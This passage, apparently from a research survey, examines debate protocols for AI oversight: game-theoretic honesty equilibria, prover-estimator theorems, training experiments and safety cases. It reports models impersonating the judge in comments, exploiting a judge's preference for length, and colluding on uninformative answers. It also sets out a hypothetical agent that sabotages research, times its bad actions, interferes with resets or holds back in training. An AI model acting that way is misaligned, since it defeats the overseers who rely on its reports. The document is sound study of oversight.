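Discussion used more than twice as many tokens as self-correction and was less accurate for all three models. For Ministral, asking one model to work carefully and check its answer was more accurate than either method and used about a twentieth as many tokens as discussion. But the same instruction doesn't always help. On a set of hard math problems, it lowered Ministral's accuracy from 24.7 to 18.7 percent. The instruction was also worded differently from the ordinary prompt, so the extra length may not explain all of the change.

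*Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that discussion slightly beat voting on average with the same budget, though it won on many questions and lost on many others. A team that could predict which questions would benefit could use discussion only on those. However, a controller that saw only three initial votes could identify questions on which discussion was safe, but not those on which it was useful.

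Nguyen and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Wunderlich and colleagues, which found that discussion beat voting when each agent had its own context instead of a shared one. The ranking may therefore depend on how an experiment counts what the agents read. By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues cite a controlled 2025 comparison by Kaesberg and colleagues in which the gain came from voting, not discussion.

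Using different models within a group may also help. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, groups of different models overturned 63.7 percent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 percent for groups of identical models. Most corrections came in the first exchange, so groups that discuss their answers could save tokens by stopping early.

These comparisons are of little use for assessing debate before a human judge, whose time costs far more than tokens. Liu and colleagues paid their judges the equivalent of $18 an hour, so an 11-minute verdict costs $3.30. At $10 per million tokens, which is within the price range Nguyen and colleagues give, $3.30 buys 330,000 tokens, more than eleven times as many as the most expensive discussion in the table used. A debate that saves such a judge one minute could use another 30,000 tokens and cost no more overall.

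## Is honesty a stable strategy?

Training moves Alice toward whatever scores well, so she will stay honest only if neither she nor Bob can gain by switching strategies. Game theory has several versions of this condition, which differ in what each side needs to know about the other.

### Three strengths of stability

Suppose Alice reports a total for the charity's ledger, and Bob has time to check only one half of the entries. Alice can be honest, or she can put a false figure in either half. The table gives Alice's score, and Bob's score is the negative of hers.

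| Alice's strategy | Bob checks the first half | Bob checks the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Honest figures | 1 | 1 |
| False figure in the first half | −1 | 2 |
| False figure in the second half | 2 | −1 |

A dominant strategy does best whatever the other players do. Honesty isn't dominant here, because if Bob always checks the first half, Alice scores 2 by putting a false figure in the second.

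In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose Bob tosses a coin to decide which half to check. Either lie then earns Alice 0.5 on average, so she does better to stay honest and earn 1. Bob can't gain by switching either, since he loses 1 whichever half he checks when Alice is honest. Honesty and the coin toss therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side (the leader) commits to a strategy, knowing that the other (the follower) will see it and respond as well as possible. If Alice leads, her best commitment is honesty. If she commits to a false figure in the first half, for example, Bob checks that half and she scores −1.

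Honesty would be dominant if the rules were changed slightly so that a trusted program picked the half at random. Either lie would then average 0.5 whatever Bob did.

The distinction matters in training because each side learns from opponents it has recently met. A Stackelberg equilibrium requires Bob to have adapted to Alice's current strategy. If he has learned to check the first half because she used to lie there, she can move her lie to the second half and score 2 until he catches up, then move it back. This cycle could repeat indefinitely. When honesty is dominant, Alice has no reason to lie even if Bob hasn't caught up.

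### The equilibrium theorem for prover-estimator debate

In prover-estimator debate, Bob estimates the probability of each sub-claim. The protocol has a Stackelberg guarantee, in which Alice commits to her strategy first and Bob responds. The proof relies on this order because it can construct a Bob who limits a liar's success only once the liar's strategy is known.

The 2025 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues states that Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind; the corrected 2026 version gives 1 − 5ε. An equilibrium is approximate if neither side could gain more than a small amount α by changing its strategy.

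The original proof compares what Alice earns by being honest with what she earns if she is sometimes wrong. Let n be the length of the question in bits. An honest Alice earns at least about 1/n on average. If she is wrong on a fraction γ of questions, Bob has a strategy that limits her to about (1 − γ)/n, so she could gain about γ/n by becoming honest. At an equilibrium she has almost nothing to gain by changing strategy, so γ must be small.

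If n is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, an honest Alice earns at least 0.000985 after the proof's small allowances are included. An Alice who is wrong on 10 percent of questions earns at most 0.000915. She could gain at least 0.00007 by becoming honest, far more than the 0.000005 that the theorem allows at an equilibrium. The gain is within that limit only when she is wrong on less than about 3.5 percent of questions, which is rounded up to 4 percent in the theorem.

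Because the theorem covers every equilibrium of this kind, training cannot settle on a dishonest one if the theorem's conditions hold. But the conditions are strict. In the original version, Alice must have a stable argument on all but a fraction ε/(4n) of questions, and be able to answer the argument's sub-claims on all but the same fraction. In the example, that fraction is 2.5 questions in a million.

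Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Alice's average score to check whether training has worked. If the score falls clearly below 1/n, she probably lacks suitable arguments or isn't using them. A high score is informative only if Bob has learned to respond well, since Alice can also score highly by lying to a careless Bob.

### A protocol that makes honesty dominant

Li and colleagues designed their October 2026 protocol so that honesty would be a dominant strategy for both sides. An honest Alice with a stable argument wins every run, whatever Bob does, so no other strategy can do better. Bob picks sub-claims at random using calculated odds, which he can follow without learning anything about how Alice lies.

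Honesty is never worse for Alice than lying, but sometimes it is no better. If Bob ignores the odds and always picks sub-claims that she answered truthfully, Alice wins every run whether or not she lies about the others, so training does not favor honesty.

Bob's strategy is dominant only in a looser sense. If he knew which of Alice's answers was false, he would do better in a single run by picking it than by following the odds. But with enough runs, following the odds brings his chance of catching her close to 1, so he has little to gain from any other strategy.

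Li and colleagues write that training toward dominant strategies is much more stable in practice than training toward Stackelberg equilibria. The circling in the ledger example is a reason to expect this, but their paper is theoretical and doesn't test it.

### When always saying "yes" is also an equilibrium

A protocol with an honest equilibrium can still fail if another equilibrium pays the agents more. Suppose the engineer asks two reviewers whether a code change is correct and pays each a dollar if their verdicts match. Half of the changes are faulty, and each reviewer independently judges a change correctly 80 percent of the time.

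If both reviewers are honest, their verdicts match 68 percent of the time. A reviewer who finds a fault has a 68 percent chance of a match by reporting it and a 32 percent chance by hiding it. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so honesty is an equilibrium. Always saying "yes, it's correct" is also an equilibrium, because if both reviewers do it, their verdicts match every time and neither can gain by changing. The reward is higher than for honesty, although the verdicts are worthless.

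When faults are rare, honesty isn't an equilibrium. If one change in ten is faulty, a reviewer who thinks she has found a fault can expect only a 38 percent chance that an honest colleague will report one too, so she would earn more by saying "yes".

Peer prediction is the study of how to reward honest reports that nobody can check, using comparisons with other people's reports. One standard remedy rewards reviewers when their verdicts on the same change match, and subtracts how often their verdicts on different changes match. With half of the changes faulty, honest reviewers score 68 − 50 = 18 points. Always saying "yes" is still an equilibrium, but reviewers who do so score 100 − 100 = 0.

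The remedy also works when faults are rare. An honest colleague reports a fault in 26 percent of all changes, but in 38 percent of those where the reviewer has found one herself. Reporting the fault therefore makes a match more likely than usual, and the payment rewards that.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models and uses the resulting scores as a training reward. The paper proves that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher expected payoff. The proof assumes that everyone has the same prior beliefs, an assumption the paper calls unrealistic and the biggest barrier to using the method in practice.

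The simple remedy also rewards reviewers who share an arbitrary habit. Suppose both reviewers say "no" whenever a change has an odd number of lines and "yes" otherwise. They always match on the same change and match half the time on different ones, so they score 50 points, far more than the 18 they would get by reading the code. Two copies of a model could easily share such a habit, and comparing their reports wouldn't expose it.

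Debate avoids part of this problem because it is a zero-sum game. In such a game, each player's average score is the same in every Nash equilibrium, so Alice and Bob can't both do better by settling on an uninformative one. This doesn't show that Alice is honest in any of them, so debate needs a separate theorem about accuracy.

### Agents who answer in turn

*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) gives an example in which adding one participant changes the equilibrium from all true answers to all false ones. Several agents know which of two answers is true, but a person doesn't. The agents answer in turn, and each sees the earlier answers. If they all agree, the person accepts their answer. Otherwise, the agents present evidence for their own answers over many rounds, and the person chooses the answer with more evidence.

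The person then randomly picks one of the agents who gave the chosen answer. The agents mainly want to be picked, but they also very slightly prefer that the person be wrong. Evidence for the true answer is slightly more convincing than evidence for the false one. The person takes all evidence at face value and ignores that the agents selected it.

Sornwanee assumes that the agents play a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each agent makes its best choice at every point in the exchange, including points that play never reaches, and expects later agents to do the same. All the agents then give the true answer if there is an even number of them, and the false one if the number is odd.

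The cases of two and three agents show why. If two agents disagree, the true answer wins because its evidence is stronger. So if the first agent gives the false answer, the second is sure to win by giving the true one. The first agent foresees this and tells the truth, and the second then has to agree or lose.

With three agents, the answer that two of them support always wins. If the first two disagree, the third decides the outcome. It has the same chance of being picked either way, so it gives the false answer because it slightly prefers a wrong verdict. Suppose the first agent has told the truth. The second would have a one-in-three chance of being picked if it agreed, but a one-in-two chance if it gave the false answer, which the third would then support. The first agent foresees that the truth would lose, so it gives the false answer, and the other two join it.

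An even number of agents allows a tie, which the evidence breaks. With an odd number, the agents' own preference settles a close contest. A second theorem reverses both assumptions, so that the agents slightly prefer the person to be right but the truth is slightly harder to support. The results also reverse. A designer would have to know which pair of assumptions holds to choose the right number of agents.

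The theorems also require both effects to be small and the exchange of evidence to be long enough to outweigh the person's initial beliefs. Real models may not reason back from the last speaker so exactly. But the example shows that competition among agents who all know the truth doesn't guarantee true answers.

### How much more does honesty pay?

Even if honesty is the only equilibrium, training has to detect that it earns more reward. The reward margin is the average reward for honesty minus the average reward for dishonesty. The agent score difference measures this kind of incentive in experiments, and a theorem can guarantee a minimum margin.

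In the original version of prover-estimator debate, the guaranteed margin is of order 1/n. In ordinary recursive debate, where Bob may have to guess which sub-claim is false, it is of order 1/n^c, where n^c is the length of the full argument. If n is 1,000 and c is 3, these margins are roughly one in a thousand and one in a billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that getting a useful training signal takes about n debates with their protocol, compared with n^c with ordinary recursion.

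Random variation in scores can raise that number considerably. In the earlier example with one false sub-claim among ten, Alice's average score is zero, but her scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. After 1,000 such debates, the standard error of her average is about 0.009, or nine times the margin. Reducing it to half the margin would take about 360,000 debates.

However, the guarantee is only a minimum. An honest Alice can earn much more by exposing Bob's poor estimates, so the margin may be large early in training and shrink as he improves.

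A small margin also means that training has to converge precisely. With n at 1,000 and ε at 0.01, the theorem applies only if neither side could gain more than 0.000005 by changing its strategy. If training stopped while each side could still gain 0.001, which would look like convergence in most experiments, the proof would not rule out Alice being wrong on every question.

In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the guaranteed margin is the chance that one run catches a false claim. That chance is 1/64 in the earlier three-level example and about one in a million with ten levels. A team can increase the margin by running many debates on each question and rewarding Alice only if she wins them all, but the judge must then answer a leaf question in every debate to produce a single reward.

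### Early training experiments

The first attempts to train debaters assigned them sides and hid the text they debated from the judge. A project by Radhakrishnan did not significantly increase judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) later reported the first significant increase, from a model that learned by debating copies of itself. The debaters had to defend a wrong answer half of the time, so the experiment tested whether training helped the judge, not whether it made a model choose the truth.

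In the same year, Kirchner and colleagues trained models to play a related game in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. One model wrote correct solutions that a small verifier could check, and another tried to get the verifier to accept wrong ones. The verifier learned from known answers, which a team overseeing harder work wouldn't have.

### Training Alice and Bob together

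In their August 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the debater choose its own answer and trained it without known answers. They trained one model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, to play both Alice and Bob on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. They compared debate with a baseline in which Alice trained alone against the same judge, and with an approximate upper bound in which a program rewarded her for matching the known answer.

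| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without Bob | 72.6% |
| Judge, after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling. More importantly, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with Bob. Without him, her reward kept rising after the peak while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less accurate. A team without known answers couldn't tell when to stop training, so it would benefit from a method that doesn't deteriorate as training continues.

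When Alice trained alone, she learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. About 90 percent of her solutions contained these comments by the time training was 30 percent complete. She didn't learn to do this in debate.

The comparison pools three baseline runs and four debate runs. Kenton and colleagues report a 99.87 percent probability that debate's peak is higher, but they acknowledge that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

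Kenton and colleagues also tested whether the two sides' strategies had stabilized. A steady win rate can't show this, because Alice and Bob might be improving at the same pace, so the researchers played each side against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Alice improved until about 40 percent of the way through training and Bob until about 25 percent. After that, the win rates were fairly steady, with no clear cycling. The versions they compared were only 5 percent of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

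Bob did not become honest. His usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but his reward was the share of votes against Alice. If the judge votes eight to none for a correct solution when Bob confirms it, and seven to one when he quibbles, he earns 0.125 by quibbling and nothing by being honest. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and he behaved the same way when his instructions told him to attack. These rewards make honesty a losing strategy for Bob whenever Alice is right, but her accuracy still improved.

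The rewards also trained Alice to ignore a prompt instructing her to give wrong answers, and she reached about the same peak accuracy. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might be harder to change than one that was only following a prompt.

The results depended on keeping Bob's critiques short. Without a word limit, he wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them. Carro and colleagues call this an open challenge.

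*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with a less encouraging result, in which Alice's accuracy rose but Bob learned to win with spurious objections. According to Kenton and colleagues, the starting model in that experiment had nearly mastered the problems, and the researchers had limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and more capable models, so comparing the two experiments doesn't show which difference mattered most.

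*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) replaces training with a method that takes less compute, in which the proposer writes up to 20 answers and submits the one that scores best. Selecting answers for the judge's approval raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect. The test used only ten programming questions, and the small gains in accuracy from selection were not statistically significant.

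Kenton and colleagues found one sign that the margin for honesty can be too small in practice. In a separate test, they kept Alice fixed and rewarded Bob for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, but he improved only slowly. When they instead rewarded him for labeling solutions correctly himself, he learned to do it well. He could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but the judge's verdicts may have been too erratic or too hard to change for his reward to reflect this.

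### A failed attempt at prover-estimator debate

Kenton and colleagues trained both sides of a simple, single-critique debate at the same time. For prover-estimator debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns from a Bob who has adapted to her.

Guan and Hou (2026) followed that advice in *When Debate Fails*. They trained two copies of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, one as the prover and one as the estimator, on questions about long texts. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with the estimator updated every round and the prover every fifth round. A stronger model answered the leaf questions in place of a human judge.

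Neither side learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the sub-claims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent throughout.

Guan and Hou conclude that incentives that hold at equilibrium don't reliably lead to strategies that training can find. But their rewards differed from those in the theory. They rewarded the estimator for matching the stronger model's verdicts on the sub-claims, as measured by the Brier score. They used the same verdicts to reward the prover for exposing poor estimates and reaching correct final answers. In the original protocol, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the judge answers only the last question.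 The equilibrium theorem therefore doesn't cover the game Guan and Hou used for training.

The prover also hardly changed. Its measured distance from the original model stayed almost flat, and it was updated only once every five rounds, or about 20 times in 100 rounds. This set-up gave the prover too weak a signal to learn from, so the experiment can't show which strategy a prover would settle on if it did learn. Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural, though they also list small models, shallow debates and unreliable verdicts among its likely causes. They propose starting with leaf questions that a program can check and training the estimator on its own until its probabilities are accurate, before training both sides together.

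## How do the criteria trade off?

Improving a protocol on one criterion usually makes it worse on another. Theorems show that some of these conflicts are unavoidable under certain assumptions. Others have appeared only in experiments or in existing protocols, and a better design might remove them.

### Hidden flaws and fragile arguments

A protocol that protects the judge from obfuscated arguments also rejects some true claims. Suppose a conclusion holds only if all 1,000 steps of an argument are right. A sound argument and an argument with one error differ at a single step, so a judge who never looks at that step cannot tell them apart. She has to accept both, reject both, or check far more steps.

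In the October 2026 protocol of Li and colleagues, the designer controls how fragile an argument may be by limiting its fractional block sensitivity. A higher limit admits more arguments but makes each run less likely to catch a false claim, so the judge needs more runs. The table gives the figures for a three-level argument in which every claim rests on a majority of 99 sub-claims.

| Limit on sensitivity | Smallest majority Alice may claim | Runs that catch a false claim with 99 percent probability |
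|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98 of 99 | 35 |
| 4 | 66 of 99 | 293 |
| 10 | 55 of 99 | 4,603 |
| 50 | 50 of 99 | About 576,000 |

Each run ends in one leaf question. With the limit at 4, Alice can't win with a majority of 60 to 39, even if that majority is real. Raising the limit to 10 would let her win, but the judge would have to answer about 4,300 more questions. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound on checks, which means that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can avoid this conflict.

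Prover-estimator debate rejects fragile arguments too. Majority votes over several pieces of evidence can make more arguments acceptable, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces soundness, because a false claim can then win if those pieces share an error.

Prover-estimator debate is also weaker than some other protocols against shifting definitions. Suppose Alice splits her claim about the online shop's code into two sub-claims. One is that every function that changes the stock count is safe, where "safe" means it takes a lock. The other is that safe functions never sell an item twice, where "safe" means they hold the lock until they have written the new count. Each sub-claim is true under its own definition of "safe", but the conclusion is false, and a judge who sees only one sub-claim will find nothing wrong. According to Buhl and colleagues, debates with cross-examination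 penalize inconsistencies between claims at the same level, while prover-estimator debate doesn't. They hope a future protocol can combine the two protections, and no theorem rules that out.

### Who does the work

A judge usually saves time by having Alice and Bob do more work. For the three-level argument with a sensitivity limit of 4, the October 2026 protocol needs 293 leaf questions. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one, but Li and colleagues point out that the computation would grow with the size of the whole tree, which has 970,299 leaf questions. Ordinary recursive debate also needs only one and doesn't require anyone to write out the tree, but Bob must find the false sub-claim at every level.

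The lower bound on checks includes the judgments that Bob predicts, so a designer can move this work from the judge to Bob but can't eliminate it while human judgment remains a black box.

The conflict between keeping the transcript short and having the judge read little is less certain. Of the two designs by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, cross-examination needs a longer transcript but often lets the judge read less than the design in which the debate follows a single path through the circuit. They also prove that a judge who reads ℓ bits never needs a debate of more than 2^ℓ rounds, or about 8.4 million rounds for 23 bits. This upper bound doesn't rule out a short debate in which the judge also reads little.

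Greater accuracy can also mean more work for Bob. In the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate, Alice gets less than a fraction 4ε of questions wrong. Halving ε at least doubles the number of sub-claims the proof allows for at each step, and the bound on Bob's size grows exponentially with that number. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Bob has to be so large, so a better proof might remove this trade-off.

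### Talking to a lone advocate

A conversation with Alice gives the judge information, but it also lets Alice learn the judge's doubts and explain them away. Which effect is larger seems to depend on what the judge lacks. Human judges who couldn't see a story did better with a consultant who could quote it, but a model judge that could read arithmetic problems in full did worse with a consultant than with no help.

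Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues note that the consultants' expected scores in the arithmetic test were consistently high, which suggests that the judge tended to accept whichever side it was given. The consultants' more forceful instructions may partly explain this.

This conflict has been observed only in experiments, and the theory of interactive proofs suggests that it isn't inherent in conversation. In an interactive proof, a verifier can question a single prover and still catch almost every false claim by asking random questions and checking the answers with exact tests. An engineer who asks Alice to explain her code has no exact test for her answers.

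### Stronger guarantees and narrower coverage

Protocols with stronger guarantees have often covered fewer questions. Doubly-efficient debate leaves out much of PSPACE so that its guarantee holds for debaters with limited computation. Prover-estimator debate covers some of what doubly-efficient debate leaves out, but with only an average-case guarantee and a weaker kind of equilibrium.

The October 2026 protocol shows that part of this pattern was avoidable. It covers the same class of stable arguments as prover-estimator debate, but Li and colleagues prove a guarantee that holds for each question and make honesty a dominant strategy.

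The next table compares seven protocols on five criteria. "Theorem" means a proof under stated assumptions, "experiment" means a measurement with people or models, and "unknown" means neither has settled the point. The symbol ρ is the sensitivity limit, and d is the number of levels.

| Protocol | Right verdicts | Flaws nobody can find | Errors by the judge | Judge's work | Reward for honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
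| Direct judging | Experiment: varies with judge and task | Unknown | Experiment: length sways some models | Experiment: about two minutes to check a passage | Experiment: positive on easy arithmetic |
| Consultancy | Experiment: mixed | Unknown | Experiment: judges often believe a wrong consultant | Experiment: about 11 minutes per claim | Experiment: lower than direct judging |
| Debate | Theorem: PSPACE, with unlimited debaters. Experiment: mixed | Experiment: people can build such arguments | Experiment: manipulation shifts verdicts | Theorem: a few bits, with unlimited debaters. Experiment: about 11 minutes per claim | Experiment: training improved Alice's accuracy but not Bob's honesty |
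| Doubly-efficient debate | Theorem: if Alice can write out the argument | Theorem: no help to a liar | Theorem: tolerates random variation. Systematic errors unknown | Theorem: one disputed step | Theorem: honesty wins. Training unknown |
| Prover-estimator debate | Theorem: most questions, with stable arguments | Theorem: no help to a liar | Unknown | Theorem: one leaf question per debate | Theorem: Stackelberg equilibrium. Experiment: one failed attempt at training |
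| October 2026 protocol | Theorem: each question, with a stable argument | Theorem: no help to a liar | Unknown | Theorem: on the order of ρ^d leaf questions | Theorem: dominant strategy. Training unknown |
| Group vote | Theorem: if votes are independent. Experiment: they often aren't | Unknown | Experiment: members share errors | Experiment: no judge, but members read a lot | Unknown |

The protocols with the most theorems have the fewest experiments. Debate has both, but its theorems describe formal debates between perfect players, while most of its experiments used a few rounds of ordinary prose. None of the seven protocols has a theorem that guarantees a correct verdict when the judge makes the same mistake every time.

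### Adding up the costs

One way to weigh these criteria comes from the economics of law. *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration* (Posner, 1973) treats legal procedure as an attempt to minimize the sum of the cost of wrong decisions and the direct cost of reaching decisions, such as the time of lawyers and judges. The expected cost of error is the probability of an error multiplied by the harm it does.

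Posner considers whether a government agency should hold a full hearing before it deports someone or revokes a license. He asks how much more often the agency would be wrong without the hearing, how much harm each mistake would do, and what the hearing would cost. A team can ask the same questions about adding a debate to its protocol.

Suppose a quick review of a code change costs $20 and gives the wrong verdict 5 percent of the time. A debate costs $120 and is wrong 1 percent of the time. If a wrong verdict costs L dollars, the expected loss is 20 + 0.05L for the review and 120 + 0.01L for the debate. The two are equal when 0.04L = 100, so L is $2,500.

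| Cost of a wrong verdict | Expected loss with the review | Expected loss with the debate |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $45 | $125 |
| $2,500 | $145 | $145 |
| $10,000 | $520 | $220 |

The same method can weigh the two kinds of error against each other. Suppose approving a faulty change costs $10,000 and rejecting a correct one costs $500. A strict protocol approves 2 percent of faulty changes and rejects 20 percent of correct ones, often because Alice's argument is fragile. A lenient protocol approves 12 percent of faulty changes and rejects 4 percent of correct ones. If one change in ten is faulty, the expected loss from error per change is $110 with the strict protocol and $138 with the lenient one. If one in twenty is faulty, the expected losses are $105 and $79. The better protocol therefore depends on how often Alice makes mistakes.

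Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also combine two criteria in a measure called expected judge score. It averages the judge's score when the agent tells the truth and the judge's score when the agent lies, weighted by how often an agent that responds to its incentives would do each. Debate ranked first on this measure in their arithmetic experiment, but the measure leaves out the resources that judging requires.

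One objection to a single total is that it needs a common unit. Posner accepts that somebody must be able, at least in principle, to price an error. An online shop can estimate the cost of selling an item twice, but a laboratory would find it much harder to price a false result in safety research.

Posner also expects these estimates to be crude. That matters less with a break-even figure, because the engineer only needs to know whether a wrong verdict costs more than $2,500. But she also needs the error rates, which are hard to measure because teams want these protocols for questions whose answers they can't check. Small uncertainties about those rates matter a lot when the stakes are high. If an error costs a billion dollars, the expected cost per verdict is $900,000 higher at an error rate of 0.1 percent than at 0.01 percent, and a test on a few hundred questions couldn't reliably tell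 those rates apart.

The error rate may also change how people behave, as Posner shows in his analysis of accidents. Suppose a company could prevent $1,000 worth of accidents by buying a $900 safety device. It would buy the device if courts always made it pay for the accidents it caused, but not if they did so only 80 percent of the time, because the device would then save it just $800. Similarly, a model may learn to write more faulty code if its training rewards the faults a judge misses. Multiplying today's error rate by the harm of each error would then underestimate the loss.

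Some rules also serve aims other than accuracy. Posner's example is the rule that excludes evidence from illegal searches in criminal trials, even though it would help establish the facts. Similarly, a company might forbid Alice and Bob from showing the judge customers' private data, even if the data would settle their dispute.

### Keeping the standards separate

The alternative is to score each criterion on its own, as some philosophers do for social practices of inquiry. Goldman (1987), in *Foundations of social epistemics*, proposes judging social procedures by their tendency to produce true beliefs. He rejects consensus as the standard, so a unanimous vote for a wrong answer would count as a failure. Goldman (2009), in *Why social epistemology is real epistemology*, asks which trial systems tend to produce the most accurate verdicts, whereas Posner judges them by total cost.

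Thagard (1997) used five criteria from Alvin Goldman's work to assess how the internet affects scientific research. Reliability is the share of true beliefs among all the beliefs a practice produces. Power is its ability to give people true answers to the questions that interest them, and fecundity is its ability to do so for many people. Speed is how quickly it produces true answers, and efficiency is how few resources it uses to produce them.

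Suppose two protocols are each given the same 1,000 questions. Protocol A answers all of them and gets 950 right. Protocol B answers only the 400 for which it finds a stable argument and gets 396 right. B is more reliable, at 99 percent compared with 95, but A is more powerful. An accuracy figure that counted only answered questions would hide A's greater power.

A protocol can also become faster without becoming more efficient. If each leaf question takes a minute, one judge needs almost five hours to answer 293 of them. A panel of 293 judges could finish in a minute, but would use the same total working time.

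We can sometimes rule out a protocol by judging it on each criterion separately, without deciding how much weight each one gets. On the exam questions in *The Cost of Consensus*, discussion used more tokens and was less accurate than one long answer, so it was the worse choice there however we weigh tokens against errors.

Choosing between two protocols is hard when neither is better on every criterion. Protocol A gives 554 more right answers than B, but also 46 more wrong ones. A team that chooses A is implicitly deciding that avoiding one wrong answer is worth less than gaining about 12 right ones. Separate standards make this trade-off visible, but the team still has to decide how much weight to give wrong answers.

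The five criteria also don't cover whether participants could gain by lying. OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the model, would score well on all five as long as the model happened to be truthful. A team that expects its participants to adapt therefore has to add a criterion for whether the protocol rewards honesty.

### How the intended use sets the bar

A team can combine the two approaches by setting minimums for the most important criteria, then choosing the protocol that meets them with the fewest resources. The right minimums depend on what the team will use the protocol for. Buhl and colleagues work them out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

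Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection for a fixed period, such as 12 hours. It then sends out something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacenter. The case depends on four claims.

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the whole game, so neither could gain much by switching to any other strategy.
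2. At any such equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Its error rate stays below a set limit during use, because debates continue to judge its actions and the developers keep training it on the results.
4. At that error rate, it can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Most of the criteria for a good protocol bear on the second claim. To support it, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge decide each branch. They need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as this process, which requires protection against obfuscated arguments. They also need evidence that the process would usually be right, and its accuracy depends on the judge's systematic errors.

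Completeness matters less for safety. If prover-estimator debate can't settle a question because the argument is unstable, Buhl and colleagues propose that it return no answer, which makes the agent less useful but no more dangerous.

The fourth claim determines whether average-case accuracy is enough, because the same average error rate can be very safe if sabotage takes many bad actions and unacceptable if it takes only one. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a session, and each action independently has a 0.1 percent chance of being bad. The chance of at least ten bad actions in the session is about one in nine million, but the chance of at least one is 63 percent.

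A hostile agent would choose when to act badly. Over 100 sessions, the same error rate allows about 100 bad actions, and the agent could save ten of them for one session. Buhl and colleagues therefore need the developers to isolate each session from the others by resetting the datacenter, but acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset. Its copies might also coordinate without communicating, because they are the same system.

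Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Before developers correct it, an agent can do at most the damage of its worst possible decision multiplied by the number of decisions between training updates. If one decision can do at most $10 of damage and the developers update the agent every 500 decisions, the limit is $5,000.

Even in a low-stakes setting, some outputs need a higher standard. The agent's final paper goes through several debates, and the company uses it only if it passes them all. This makes a false paper less likely to get through, but it also rejects more good papers.

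Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind. A major gap is that nobody can reliably show that a model isn't holding back during training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases, including this one, for departing from established practice in safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. On that view, a team should decide which errors it can tolerate before it chooses a protocol, and revise that decision as it learns more.

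When a single error could do unacceptable harm, the third and fourth claims fail. Training the agent after a disaster is too late to prevent it, and an agent that behaved well in training might behave differently once it had a chance to do serious damage. A guarantee for each question, like the one Li and colleagues prove, would strengthen the second claim, but the third and fourth would still fail.

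Buhl and colleagues suggest checking possible actions before the agent takes them, using methods similar to continued training. If the company checked every action with the October 2026 protocol, a session of 1,000 actions could require 293,000 leaf questions in the three-level example. No human judge could answer that many in 12 hours, so a model would have to answer them instead, and the case would depend on that model's errors.
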